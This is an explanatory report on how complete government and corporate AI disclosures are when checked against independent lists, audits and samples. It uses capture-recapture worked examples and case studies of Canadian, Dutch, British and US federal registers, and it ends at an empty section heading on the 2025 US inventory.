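# How complete are self-reported AI disclosures compared with independently compiled evidence?

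## What is being compared, and how can anyone measure what a disclosure leaves out?

A self-reported AI disclosure is information that an organisation publishes or files about its own artificial intelligence, such as which systems it uses, what went wrong with them, how it tested a model, or whether it kept a safety promise. Disclosure may be voluntary or required by law. Independent evidence is information on the same matter from a source the organisation does not control. Comparing the two can show how much a disclosure leaves out, but it takes some care because the independent evidence has gaps of its own and often covers slightly different things.

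### Four kinds of self-report

Public bodies publish lists of the AI or other automated systems they use, called algorithm registers. In *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024) found 83 such lists worldwide, 75 of them active. Thirteen came from universities, civil-society groups or private organisations, and so count as independent evidence. Legal requirements for registers vary by country. A 2020 US executive order required each federal agency to list its AI uses, except classified and sensitive ones. The British government introduced a recording standard and later announced that departments would have to follow it.

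An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, and an incident report is an account of such an event by the company or agency that built or ran the system. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues note in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). In the United States, companies that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about their material risks, including those from AI.

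AI developers publish model cards, also called system cards, which describe a model's purpose, tests, limits and risks. They also write statements about their safety commitments, which set out the dangers they test for, what they will do if they find them, and sometimes whether they did it. Both began as voluntary practices, but California's SB 53, a 2025 law, made parts of them mandatory for the largest developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

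### Where outside evidence comes from

State auditors usually have the most power, because the law lets them open an agency's files and question its staff. Anyone else can file a freedom-of-information request, a formal demand for a public body's records. These requests have had mixed results with algorithms. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena describe a Spanish case in which a request and later interviews revealed some facts about a model that the social security administration had used since 2018 to manage sick leave, but left many questions unanswered. In El Salvador, a citizen asked for the source code of the health ministry's computer systems, and the country's information institute sealed all 49 of them for seven years.

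Court records are another source. Judges can order an organisation to hand over details of a system when a case depends on them, but may keep those details from the public. Journalists find systems and failures that somebody noticed and was willing to talk about. Outside testers run a model and compare the results with what its developer published.

For AI failures, much of this material ends up in databases. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, surveyed these databases and found only three that try to capture publicly available information on AI harms in general: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

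Outside evidence is not always the better record. California requires companies to report on their self-driving cars to the state's motor vehicle department, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses those mandatory reports as the ground truth for judging the AI Incident Database. Phases of risk inferred from the database alone agreed with the official data at close to chance level (a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). For self-driving cars, the mandatory reports are therefore the better starting point for following the trend.

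### Coverage, field completeness and accuracy

People who call a disclosure incomplete can mean different things. Coverage is the share of items belonging on a list that appear on it. Field completeness is the share of required details that an entry fills in. Accuracy is whether what the disclosure says is true, regardless of how much it says.

Suppose a city runs 20 automated systems, and its rules require ten details about each. Its register lists 18 of them but gives only each system's name, purpose and department in charge, so its coverage is 90% and its field completeness is 30%. A neighbouring city also runs 20 systems but publishes only four entries, each with all ten fields filled, so its coverage is 20% and its field completeness is 100%. A visitor to the two websites will probably think better of the neighbour, because every entry there is full and nothing shows that 16 systems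 are missing. A full entry can also be wrong, for example if it lists an official as reviewing every decision when in practice the software's output goes straight to the applicant.

Field completeness also depends on how many fields the form has. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found that the US federal inventory held 710 systems with ten fields each, while the British records had 37 fields. A British record with half its fields blank would contain more information than a full American one but score lower for completeness. Some details are missing from the forms themselves. Of the registers they mapped, 69 gave each system's name and 68 described what it does. They found none that recorded how often officials overrule a system's decisions, or whom it had benefited or harmed.

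These qualities also differ in how hard they are to check. Anyone can measure field completeness by reading the entries. Checking accuracy requires examining the system behind each entry. Coverage is the hardest to check because it requires evidence about items missing from the list, and most methods in this area are designed to address that problem.

### Matching the scopes

Every disclosure has a scope, the rule that decides what it must include. A missing item is an omission only if it falls within that scope. A reporter who discovers a classified AI system at a US agency has not found an omission in the agency's AI inventory, because the inventory excludes classified systems by design.

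Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors in securities filings before and after each incident. Half of the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company never disclosed. The filings disclosed the risk type in 67% of cases for system failures, such as errors and security holes, but in 2% of cases for harms to society, such as damage to the information ecosystem or to democratic processes. But the law requires companies to disclose only risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Harm that falls on the public and costs the company nothing is outside that rule, so much of the gap may come from the rule rather than from companies breaking it.

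The undisclosed share also depended on how closely a disclosure had to match an incident. The 50% figure comes from sorting risks into 24 types. The share fell to 42% with seven broad categories, and to 26% when any mention of any AI harm counted as disclosure. All three figures come from the same filings and incidents, so a percentage of this kind means little without its matching rule.

Definitions of an incident vary too. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, whereas Allmendinger and colleagues screened the OECD's records for cases where harm had occurred. To count incidents, the OECD monitor groups news articles within a four-day window, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes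 that coverage of one event can last months or years, so a single incident may become several entries. A company that correctly reported the incident once would then appear to have omitted most of those entries.

The clearest model of how to match scopes comes from outside AI. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared the official US record of people killed by police in 2015 with a list of 1,146 deaths that *The Guardian* had compiled from news reports. The newspaper's definition was broader than the official one, so the researchers first removed 60 cases that the official category did not clearly cover. These included 27 people struck by vehicles, 23 who died in custody without a clear sign that officers had caused the death, and six victims of domestic violence by officers. That left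 1,086 deaths that the official record should have contained.

### Why an outside list is usually a lower bound

Once the scopes match, the simplest test is to count how many items on the outside list are missing from the self-report. This proves that omissions exist but not how many there are, because no list is sure to be complete. Even official lists can have gaps. When Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena checked, Amsterdam's own register had four systems and the Dutch national register had 41 for the city, with two on both. The city had therefore registered at least 43 systems, and neither list shows how many more there were.

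The contents of independently compiled lists depend on which events attract attention. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), reports that its largest block of records comes from one independent research site, that companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in it, and that safeguards that worked seldom appear. Its counts are therefore not estimates of how often agents fail, and a company with many entries may simply be more open than its rivals.

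An outside list can also overcount if it contains duplicates, false allegations or items beyond the scope. It is a lower bound on the total only after someone has removed these entries.

### Estimating what nobody listed

Capture–recapture estimates a total, including items that nobody listed, from the overlap between two incomplete lists. It began as a way to count animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back, and later makes a second catch. If a fifth of the fish in the second catch are marked, the marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

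With lists, appearing on one of them plays the part of the mark. Call the number of items on the register n1, the number on the outside list n2, the number on both m, and the unknown total N. If an item's presence on one list has no bearing on its chance of being on the other, the register should contain about the same share of the outside list as it does of everything:

m / n2 = n1 / N

Rearranging this gives the two-list formula:

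N = n1 × n2 / m

*Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) derives the same formula from probabilities. An item has a chance of n1/N of being on the register and n2/N of being on the outside list. If the lists are independent, the chance that it is on both is the product of the two. That chance is also m/N, so setting the two expressions equal gives N = n1 × n2 / m.

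In an invented example, a government's register lists 60 AI systems. Journalists compile a list of 50 from information requests and news reports, and 12 systems are on both lists. Together the lists name 98 different systems (60 + 50 − 12). If those were all the systems, the register's coverage would be 61%. But the formula gives an estimated total of 250 systems (60 × 50 / 12). On that estimate, the register's coverage is 24% (60/250), its undercount is 76%, and 152 systems are on neither list. The overlap gives the same 24%, since the register includes 12 of the journalists' 50 systems.

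When the overlap is small, the plain formula tends to run high. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here that is 61 × 51 / 13 − 1, or about 238 systems. The correction also avoids division by zero when the lists have nothing in common. The estimate is still imprecise because the lists share only 12 systems. Using the variance formula from Doerfler, Mao and colleagues' *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025), the standard error is about 49, which gives a rough 95% range of 142 to 334 systems.

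In the police study, Feldman and colleagues estimated a total of 1,166 deaths. They estimated that 523 were in the official record, 1,086 were on the newspaper's list and 487 were on both, which left about 44 on neither. By these estimates, the official record covered 44.9% of the deaths and the newspaper's list 93.1%.

### What the formula takes for granted

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) gives the method's standard assumptions: the population stays fixed, every member has the same chance of capture, the lists are independent, and members are matched across lists without error.

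A fixed population means the two lists cover the same systems over the same period. If the journalists' list includes software the government switched off before drawing up the register, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises, even though nobody concealed anything.

Failing to match two records of the same system also lowers the register's estimated coverage. This can happen easily because registers and news reports often use different names for one system. If the journalists failed to recognise three of the 12 shared systems, m would drop to 9, the estimated total would rise to 333, and the register's coverage would appear to be 18%. Feldman and colleagues could not find death records for 95 of their 1,086 cases. They assumed that the official record had classified these deaths correctly at the same rate as the rest, about 45%, instead of treating them all as omissions.

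Equal chances and independence cause the most trouble, and in practice they are hard to separate. Some systems are well known. A welfare algorithm that has been through a public scandal is likely to be on the register, because the ministry can hardly leave it out, and on the journalists' list as well. A tool that sorts incoming post in a regional office may be on neither. Suppose the government really runs 350 systems, of which 50 are well known, and that within each group the two lists are independent:

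| | In use | On the register | On the outside list | On both | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known systems | 50 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 50 |
| Obscure systems | 300 | 40 | 30 | 4 | 300 |
| All systems, pooled | 350 | 60 | 50 | 12 | 250 |

The bottom row has the same counts as the earlier example (60, 50 and 12). An analyst who sees only those counts will estimate a total of 250 and coverage of 24%, when the true total is 350 and coverage is 17%. The well-known systems increase the overlap, which lowers the estimated total, and the analyst can't detect this error from the counts alone.

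Splitting the data into groups corrects the error here, because the formula is right within each row. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) recommends this kind of split to reduce the problem, and adds that independence cannot be verified from the data themselves. Splitting works only if the analyst knows which traits make a system visible.

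A bias in this direction is common, and it also arises when one list draws on the other, as when journalists start from the government's own publications. US figures on killings by police show how much it can change an estimate. The Justice Department's statistical bureau, BJS, compared two government lists for 2003 to 2009 and 2011. It estimated 7,427 killings, of which one list had 49%, the other 46%, and the two together 72%. Lum and Ball objected that the lists were probably not independent. Officials in 26 states had relied solely on the media to find deaths for one list, and a death prominent enough to make the news was also more likely to reach the other list. Lum and Ball could not calculate the strength of this link from only two lists, so they used plausible values from killings in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, where they had three or more lists. In all five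 countries, most pairs of lists overlapped more than they would by chance. This correction raised the estimated US total to about 10,000, with roughly half of the killings on neither list.

The correction matters much less when the lists overlap heavily. Feldman and colleagues applied the strongest link between lists that Lum and Ball had reported, and their estimated total rose only from 1,166 to 1,233, while official coverage fell from 44.9% to 42.4%. Nearly every death in the official record was also on the newspaper's list, so few deaths were likely to be missing from both. The correction would matter much more for an AI register that shares only 12 systems with a press list of 50.

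The formula can also underestimate a register's coverage. An investigator who wants to expose gaps in the register will look hardest for systems that are not on it, which makes the overlap too small and the estimated total too high. In the extreme case, the investigator publishes only unregistered systems and the overlap, m, is zero. Chapman's version would then turn 60 registered and 50 unregistered systems into an absurd estimate of 3,110. It is therefore worth checking how an outside list was compiled before using it in the formula. If its compilers searched without regard to the register, the formula is more likely to overestimate coverage, and the result is best read as a ceiling.

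A third list helps because it lets an analyst estimate how strongly inclusion in any one list is associated with inclusion in another. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources for this reason, but its review found only one study that used three. Lists of AI systems with enough detail to match entries across them are even rarer.

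### Drawing a random sample instead

A better design avoids this problem. Instead of relying on an existing outside list, an auditor draws a random sample from everything that might belong on the register and checks each case. Because the sample is random, neither a system's fame nor its presence on the register affects its chance of being selected, so the sample is independent of the register. Doerfler and colleagues stress that the self-reported list then does not need to be representative.

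The auditor needs something to draw from. The register itself will not do, since it is the thing under test, but a list that exists for another purpose may. Suppose the government with 350 systems has 1,000 software contracts, and each system corresponds to one of them. The auditor picks 200 contracts at random, reads the files, talks to the staff and finds 70 AI systems within the register's scope. Twelve of the 70 are on the register. Coverage is therefore 12/70, or 17%, and the two-list formula gives 60 × 70 / 12 = 350. Both figures are right, where the journalists' list had led to 24% and 250. (The numbers here come out exactly for the sake of the example. A real sample of this size would leave a margin of roughly 10% to 28% around the coverage figure.)

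Doerfler and colleagues applied the design to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospitals had reported recurrences in 64 of them. Reviewers checked the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, 12 of which the hospitals had reported. The other 19 were among the 188 sampled patients with no confirmed hospital report. Applying that rate to all 965 such patients gives about 97 unreported recurrences. Adding the 64 known ones brings the total to about 161, with a 95% range of 130 to 204, so the hospitals had reported about 40% of recurrences. Chapman's formula gave a similar total from the same data but a much wider range, 120 to 263, because it does not use the known number of patients.

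*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) advises drawing the sample only after voluntary reporting has closed, so that the sampling cannot change who comes forward. For a register, that means saving a copy before anyone learns which files the auditor will open. Otherwise, the agency could add missing entries for those files only.

The design has weak points. A sample of contracts will never include a free chatbot that staff use without one. The results also depend on the auditor's judgement, and even in Atlanta the reviewers rejected three recurrences that an earlier check had confirmed. Rare events are harder to detect than systems in daily use. If one case file in 5,000 records a serious AI failure, a sample of 200 will most likely contain none. A journalist cannot pull 200 contracts at random and question the people behind each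 one, so the method is open mainly to state auditors and others given access by law or agreement.

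## How many government systems do official registers miss in Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom?

In 2023 and 2024, researchers, auditors and campaigners in Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom compiled lists of government AI systems, and the official registers had only 5% to 11% as many entries. These percentages exaggerate the undercount, because the outside lists include abandoned trials, internal tools and other systems that nobody had to register. Leaving those out closes much of the gap, though probably not all of it. All three governments have since published many more entries, so the percentages are out of date, but the longer registers are not necessarily more complete.

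### Canada: 303 tools and 18 assessments

Since 2019, a federal directive has required Canadian agencies to assess the likely effects of automated systems that help make administrative decisions. The government publishes these algorithmic impact assessments online, and 18 were listed in April 2024. By then, Joanna Redden, an associate professor at Western University, had compiled a register of 303 automated tools. Both numbers come from CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*.

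Redden compiled her register over two years, with some help, from news reports, documents tabled in Parliament and access-to-information requests. Federal agencies used 95% of the tools in it, or about 288, so the official list was about 6% as long as the federal part of her register. The Treasury Board, which runs the official list, replied that the directive covers only uses of AI with a direct impact on people or businesses, and that many federal applications have no such impact.

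Some of Redden's examples support this reply. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency scans a social network of wildlife sightings for invasive species, the fisheries department looks for marine mammals in aerial photographs, and the navy tried a voice assistant for relaying commands to ships. Other examples are the kind of system the directive is meant to cover. The immigration department sorts visa applications and picks out eligible ones, and the bankruptcy office flags debtors who may have broken the rules. A tax agency tool that predicts how a court would rule on a case falls in between.

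Redden's register also includes projects that had ended. The defence department stopped using AI to shortlist job candidates in March 2021, and the public health agency dropped a project that searched social media for warning signs of suicide. Redden said her sources often did not show when a system had started or whether it was still running. Even a complete list of systems in current use should be shorter than hers.

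The directive's scope could explain the whole gap only if about 6% of the federal tools fell under it. Two other counts suggest that the true share was higher. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of the systems in a newer federal register were for government employees, which leaves 14% with public or mixed users. If 14% of Redden's federal tools were in scope, the 18 assessments covered at most 45% of about 40 tools. In a Dutch survey described below, about a third of government AI systems affected citizens or businesses directly. Applying that share to Redden's federal tools puts about 93 in scope, of which the assessments covered at most 19%.

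On these assumptions, the Treasury Board's argument explains between 70% and 90% of the gap and leaves between 22 and 75 tools without a published assessment. The lower number is probably too low, because a tool for employees can still affect the public, as the visa-sorting system used by immigration officers affects applicants. But removing projects that had ended would reduce both numbers.

Redden's register also had gaps. Das and colleagues cite a finding that about 12 of her 303 tools (4%) had a publicly available government assessment, while the official list had 18. If the two figures date from about the same time, her register missed around six systems that the government had already made public.

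### Canada's AI register of 2025

Canada's federal government published its first general AI register on 28 November 2025. The register covers systems at every stage from early research to full use, but leaves out AI built into low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Das and colleagues counted 409 systems, of which 39% were in production and 44% in development.

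The new register is longer than Redden's. The government compiled it from impact assessments, access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and two existing government inventories (Government of Canada, 2025), rather than starting by asking every agency what it runs. Departments then validated the entries. Redden also used access requests and parliamentary documents, so the two lists are not independent, and a capture–recapture estimate based on them would probably make the register look more complete than it is.

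The register names 42 organisations, while the Canadian government has more than 200 departments and agencies. Some of the others may have no AI, but that is unlikely to be true of all of them. In the Dutch survey discussed below, 80% of organisations were using or testing AI, and in the British survey, 74% were using, piloting or planning it. Those surveys concentrated on large or influential bodies, so the percentages do not apply to small Canadian agencies. Even so, the register lists few enough organisations to suggest that it omits some entirely.

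Das and colleagues also searched the register for Chinook, which the immigration department uses to process visa, study permit and work permit applications, but did not find it by name. The government may have listed it under another name or left it out. Its absence would make the register incomplete only if Chinook counts as AI under the register's rules.

Most of the study examines the content of the entries. The researchers coded all 409 descriptions against a framework that covers the algorithm, the agency's procedures around it, and the judgement left to staff. About a quarter (24.4%) did not specify what data the system used, and others gave only a phrase such as "internal documents". Many described error-prone tasks, such as classifying or summarising documents, without mentioning that the results could be wrong. Few explained how staff learn to use a system or recognise its mistakes,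 and few mentioned a completed impact assessment.

The clearest example is Fuzzy Search, a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Yet its entry has almost nothing on how officers review the flags. A traveller can't tell from the entry whether an officer may ignore a flag or whether it automatically triggers a search.

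Some of these gaps are incomplete entries, and others come from the form itself. The register has a field for data sources, so an entry without them is incomplete, and the government acknowledged at the launch that some entries were incomplete. The fields that Das and colleagues list do not include staff training or officers' discretion, so an agency could fill in the whole form without mentioning either. The coding also involved interpretation. One author did the first round, the team settled disagreements by discussion, and they did not calculate how often separate coders would have agreed.

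The government plans to replace this version by the end of 2026. In June 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* listed the work as a draft in progress and on schedule. The new entries are meant to cover how each model was trained and checked, and how the agency identifies and reduces bias. That would fill many of the technical gaps. The plan does not mention staff training, and more detailed entries will not add the missing organisations.

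### The Netherlands: 22 of 433 systems

Dutch public bodies publish their algorithms in a national Algorithm Register. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they were using, were testing or had tested in the past five years. All 70 replied, naming 433 systems. Only 22 (5%) were in the register, according to the court's report *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024). This is a better measure than the Canadian one because it shows how many systems appear on both lists, not just the length of each.

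But the 433 systems included 167 trials in progress and 141 systems or trials that had ended. Only 120 were in regular use, and the status of the other five was unknown. Not every system had to be in the register either, and the auditors counted before two deadlines had passed. National policy gave organisations until the end of 2025 to publish their "impactful" algorithms, and the European Union's AI Act, as the court described it in 2024, would require them to register high-risk systems in 2026.

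The 5% figure changes a good deal with the choice of denominator:

| Systems that the organisations named | Number | Share in the register |
|---|---|---|
| All systems | 433 | 5% |
| Direct impact on citizens or businesses | 140 | 16% at most |
| In regular use | 120 | 18% at most |
| Rated high-risk, in use or on trial | 30 | 73% at most |

The last three percentages are upper limits, because they assume that all 22 registered systems belong to each group. The groups also overlap. The court did not publish a figure for the most relevant systems, which are those that are in use and directly affect the public. If direct impact was as common among systems in use as among all 433, there were about 39 such systems, and the register could have held between 0% and 56% of them. The 5% figure is therefore a fair measure of how much government AI the public could look up in 2024, but not of whether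 organisations were following the rules.

The figure of 433 is also self-reported. The court checked the replies for blank fields but not for missing systems or wrong answers. It excluded military and national security systems, as well as AI that civil servants use on their own accounts. One organisation warned the auditors that bought software increasingly contains AI, so a public body can acquire it without knowing. Because the survey compares what organisations told the auditors with what they had told the public, it cannot reveal systems that they kept from both or did not know they had.

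The police reported 23 systems in use and the employee insurance agency, UWV, reported 10, the two highest counts. Together they account for more than a quarter of the 120 systems, so an auditor checking the replies could start with them.

### When organisations rate their own risk

The AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk and sets stricter rules for the higher ones. The Dutch organisations rated their own systems. Of the 287 they were using or testing, they rated 155 as minimal risk, 60 as limited and 30 as high, and did not know the level of the other 42. A minimal rating brings no further duties, while a high one brings strict requirements for data quality, accuracy and risk management. The court concluded that organisations therefore have an incentive to choose a low rating.

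Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Netherlands Court of Audit, said in the court's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* that one problem was that the government had to assess the risks itself. He called for some form of oversight and control.

The auditors found signs that the risk ratings were unreliable, but did not show that anyone had lowered a rating on purpose. Of three organisations that used AI to compare fingerprints, one rated its system minimal risk, another limited and the third high. These differences could be legitimate, because the Act rates the use of a system rather than the technology. Another organisation admitted that it had not yet done a proper classification and expected some of its ratings to change. For 54% of the 287 systems, organisations had made no risk assessment or did not know whether they had.

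A wrong risk rating can hide missing entries in a register. Suppose an agency has ten high-risk systems and registers five, so its coverage is 50%. If it wrongly rates the other five as minimal risk, its measured coverage rises to 100%, although the public sees the same five entries. An auditor who accepts the ratings will find nothing missing. The Dutch rule on impactful algorithms offers some protection, because a system can be impactful without being high-risk under the Act, but that label also depends on judgement. A check of completeness therefore has to include the systems that an agency considers out of scope.

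### The 2% estimate and the growth of the Dutch register

Open State's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) gives a lower figure than the court's. The Dutch foundation, which campaigns for open government, found 610 algorithms in the register in December 2024, 286 of them labelled "impactful". It estimated that the government was using or developing about 16,000 impactful algorithms, so the register covered less than 2% of them.

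The estimate of 16,000 comes from multiplying 1,600 public organisations by an average of ten impactful algorithms each. The developers of a Dutch human-rights assessment for algorithms supplied the average, putting the number at around 20 for larger municipalities and around five for smaller ones. Nobody had counted the algorithms, so the result depends on this average. The register would cover 3.6% of impactful algorithms if the average were five, and 9% if it were two.

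The court's survey does not establish how much the register covers. It counted 140 systems with direct impact, about two per organisation, but included only AI that learns from data. The register also includes simpler algorithms that follow rules written by people, such as a decision tree for benefit claims. The court's figure also includes trials that had ended. Open State's 2% is best read as a guess that coverage was very low.

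Its simpler counts are more reliable. Only 114 of the 342 Dutch municipalities had published anything in the register, and five of the 15 ministries had published nothing. It is hard to believe that two-thirds of municipalities have no algorithm that affects their residents, since their work includes property valuations and parking fines, though a small town might have none. Organisations had also ticked a box to say that they had done a data protection assessment for 127 algorithms and a human-rights assessment for 15, but the register contained none of these assessments.

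The register has grown quickly since then. It held 675 algorithms on 1 January 2025 and 1,000 by September, according to a letter to parliament from the interior ministry, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025). Even if all 1,000 were impactful, they would be only 6% of Open State's estimate.

Members of parliament had asked whether the law should make registration compulsory. In the letter, state secretary E. van Marum replied that it was too early for this. He wrote that departments had promised to register their high-risk AI by the end of 2025, and that the government was developing standards for auditing its use of algorithms. He had also asked the Auditdienst Rijk, the central government's own audit service, to test the quality and completeness of the register.

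Such a test could show how complete the register is, which the growth figures cannot. The register can grow every month without becoming more complete if organisations adopt new algorithms as fast as they register old ones. But if the auditors only ask organisations which algorithms they use, as the Court of Audit did, they will again miss any that the organisations do not know about or prefer not to mention. Checking a random sample of contracts or case files would avoid that problem.

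### The United Kingdom: two outside lists and six official records

The British government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing algorithmic tools, in November 2021. At first the government encouraged public bodies to use the template but did not require it. In February 2023 the Public Law Project (2023), a legal charity, launched its own register, which listed 41 automated tools at a time when the official records described six. By October 2023 the charity's register listed 55.

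That autumn, the National Audit Office surveyed 89 departments and other government bodies, and 87 replied. Of these, 32 reported a total of 74 AI uses in full operation (*Use of artificial intelligence in government*, 2024). The six official records therefore amounted to 11% of the charity's list and 8% of the audit office's count.

The two outside counts measure different things, so they should not be added together. The Public Law Project included police forces, local councils and regulators, and looked for automated tools that make or inform decisions about people. The National Audit Office covered only central government and counted machine learning whether or not it affected anyone. It left out simple automation, AI included by default in standard software, and staff's occasional use of public chatbots. Its survey also gave a total without naming the systems, so they cannot be looked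 up in the official records.

Many of the 74 uses did not need a record. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions that affect the public, or that interact with the public directly. The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives as examples an algorithm that scores people to help decide whether they are eligible for benefits and a chatbot on a council's website. The tax authority's digital assistant, which answers customers' questions, clearly qualifies, but a map of English habitats that the conservation agency Natural England makes from satellite images probably does not.

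The survey allows a rough estimate of the gap within scope. Of the 32 bodies with working AI, 21 used it to support operational decisions, such as those on eligibility, priority or enforcement, so there were at least 21 such uses. If all of them affected the public enough to need a record, the six official records covered at most 29% of them. Those records may also have included tools outside the survey, which would make the true share smaller.

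The organisations' own answers are consistent with this, as only eight of the 32 said they always or usually complied with the standard. These answers are also self-reported, but organisations have little reason to understate their compliance to an auditor. Publication was still voluntary, so none of them was breaking a rule.

Part of the problem was that 15 of the 32 bodies kept no internal register of the AI they had in operation, so they had no list to publish from. The National Audit Office thought this might be because each one had so little AI, typically one or two uses. As the number of uses grows, an organisation without a register will find it harder to say what it runs, even if it is willing to publish everything.

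### What changed when publication became mandatory

The UK government announced in February 2024 that it would make its algorithmic transparency standard mandatory for departments. On 17 December, it published the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), which sets out the bodies and tools the rule covers, and released a batch of new records.

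The number of records rose steeply. A parliamentary committee, cited in LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’*, said there were 33 in January 2025 and warned that slow progress was putting public trust at risk. The Data in Government blog's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 by early May, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. That implies there were only about six a year earlier, the same number as in February 2023. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125 by April 2026.

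The voluntary scheme had produced about six records in two and a half years, and a little under two years later there were about 20 times as many. The new rule is the most likely reason, but other things changed too. Departments were adopting more AI, so some records describe tools that did not exist in 2023. The government also set departments a deadline at the end of 2025 and, from July that year, helped public bodies find their tools and write the records. The announcement alone seems to have had little effect, since there were still only 33 records 11 months later.

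The Dutch register grew by 325 entries in about eight months without a legal duty, so governments can get entries published without legislation. But Dutch ministries also faced pressure from repeated parliamentary motions and from deadlines they had agreed to. The British duty likewise comes from government policy, not an act of Parliament.

In December 2025 the government announced that departments had met their deadline. They had published a record for every in-scope tool that they had identified by March 2025. This left out tools identified later and the tools of arm's-length bodies, the semi-independent public organisations that carry out much of central government's work. The mandatory rule covers many of these bodies, but the December deadline did not apply to them. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* nevertheless describes the result as "a full picture" of how central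 government services use data and algorithms.

The 100% completion rate covers only the tools that departments "identified". Departments drew up the list themselves and published a record for every tool on it, so the rate would be 100% however many tools they overlooked. There is reason to doubt that they found every tool, because almost half of the bodies with working AI in the 2023 survey kept no register of it.

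Both older outside counts are now shorter than the official list, so they are too small to test the claim. The Public Law Project's register could still provide a simple check, because it names its tools. Anyone could search the official records for each departmental tool that is still in use. The share found would probably be an upper limit on coverage, because departments are unlikely to forget a tool that campaigners have already exposed.

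## How complete are the disclosures that American law requires of agencies and employers?

US federal agencies, New York State agencies and employers in New York City must by law publish information about AI they use. The latest round of federal reporting produced 3,611 entries. New York State's record has 19 entries, and a search of 391 employers' websites found 18 of the audits that the city requires. All three records are incomplete, but the size of the gaps is hard to measure because the reporting organisations also decide which of their systems the law covers.

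### What federal agencies must list

Congress has since written into law the 2020 executive order's requirement that agencies keep AI inventories. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that collects the inventories, set out the latest rules in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Agencies must list each "use case", meaning a specific purpose for which they develop, buy or use AI. They must include projects in development, pilots and working systems, and report a retired use once more before dropping it. They must also list AI built into other software and AI supplied by contractors. Unlike the British standard, the rules cover internal tools that do not affect the public. Agencies are supposed to include a use when in doubt.

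The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and national security systems at other agencies are exempt. Agencies can also leave out basic and applied research, unless it is meant to produce a tool for their own use or already influences decisions about people. For 20 common office uses, such as summarising long reports or unlocking a phone by face recognition, they only have to confirm that the use exists. Agencies can omit from the public version anything that freedom-of-information law would let them withhold, but they can't omit information to avoid embarrassment. An agency that uses no AI has to post a notice saying so.

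These rules allow fewer reasons for omitting an entry than the Canadian, Dutch or British rules do. But in its guidance, OMB commits only to reviewing submissions against the required data fields, and that review will not reveal AI uses missing from the submissions.

### The early inventories

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the fiscal year 2022 AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies with what federal guidance required. Three agencies reported no AI uses, and the other 20 reported about 1,200, most of them still in planning. Five of the 20 gave full information for every use, while 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some left out required details such as the stage of development, and two listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

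Three-quarters of the inventories had faults, but the share of faulty entries may have been much lower, since a few bad entries were enough to put an agency among the 15 with faulty inventories. GAO also started from the agencies' own lists, so it could not count the uses they had left out. At least one agency was slow to correct its inventory. The Department of Homeland Security responded to GAO's recommendation by sending its 2023 inventory, and GAO found gaps in that one too.

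Stanford University researchers estimated that more than 70 agencies were required to publish an inventory, but the government's website listed inventories from only 27 in 2023, according to FedScoop's *Policy experts see missing pieces in agencies’ AI use case disclosures*. That left at least 43 without a listed inventory, though some may have had no AI to report. The Stanford researchers and others were also concerned that many agencies were leaving out uses they had made public elsewhere. An OMB spokesperson told FedScoop that agencies were ultimately responsible for the accuracy of their inventories.

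### The 2025 inventory

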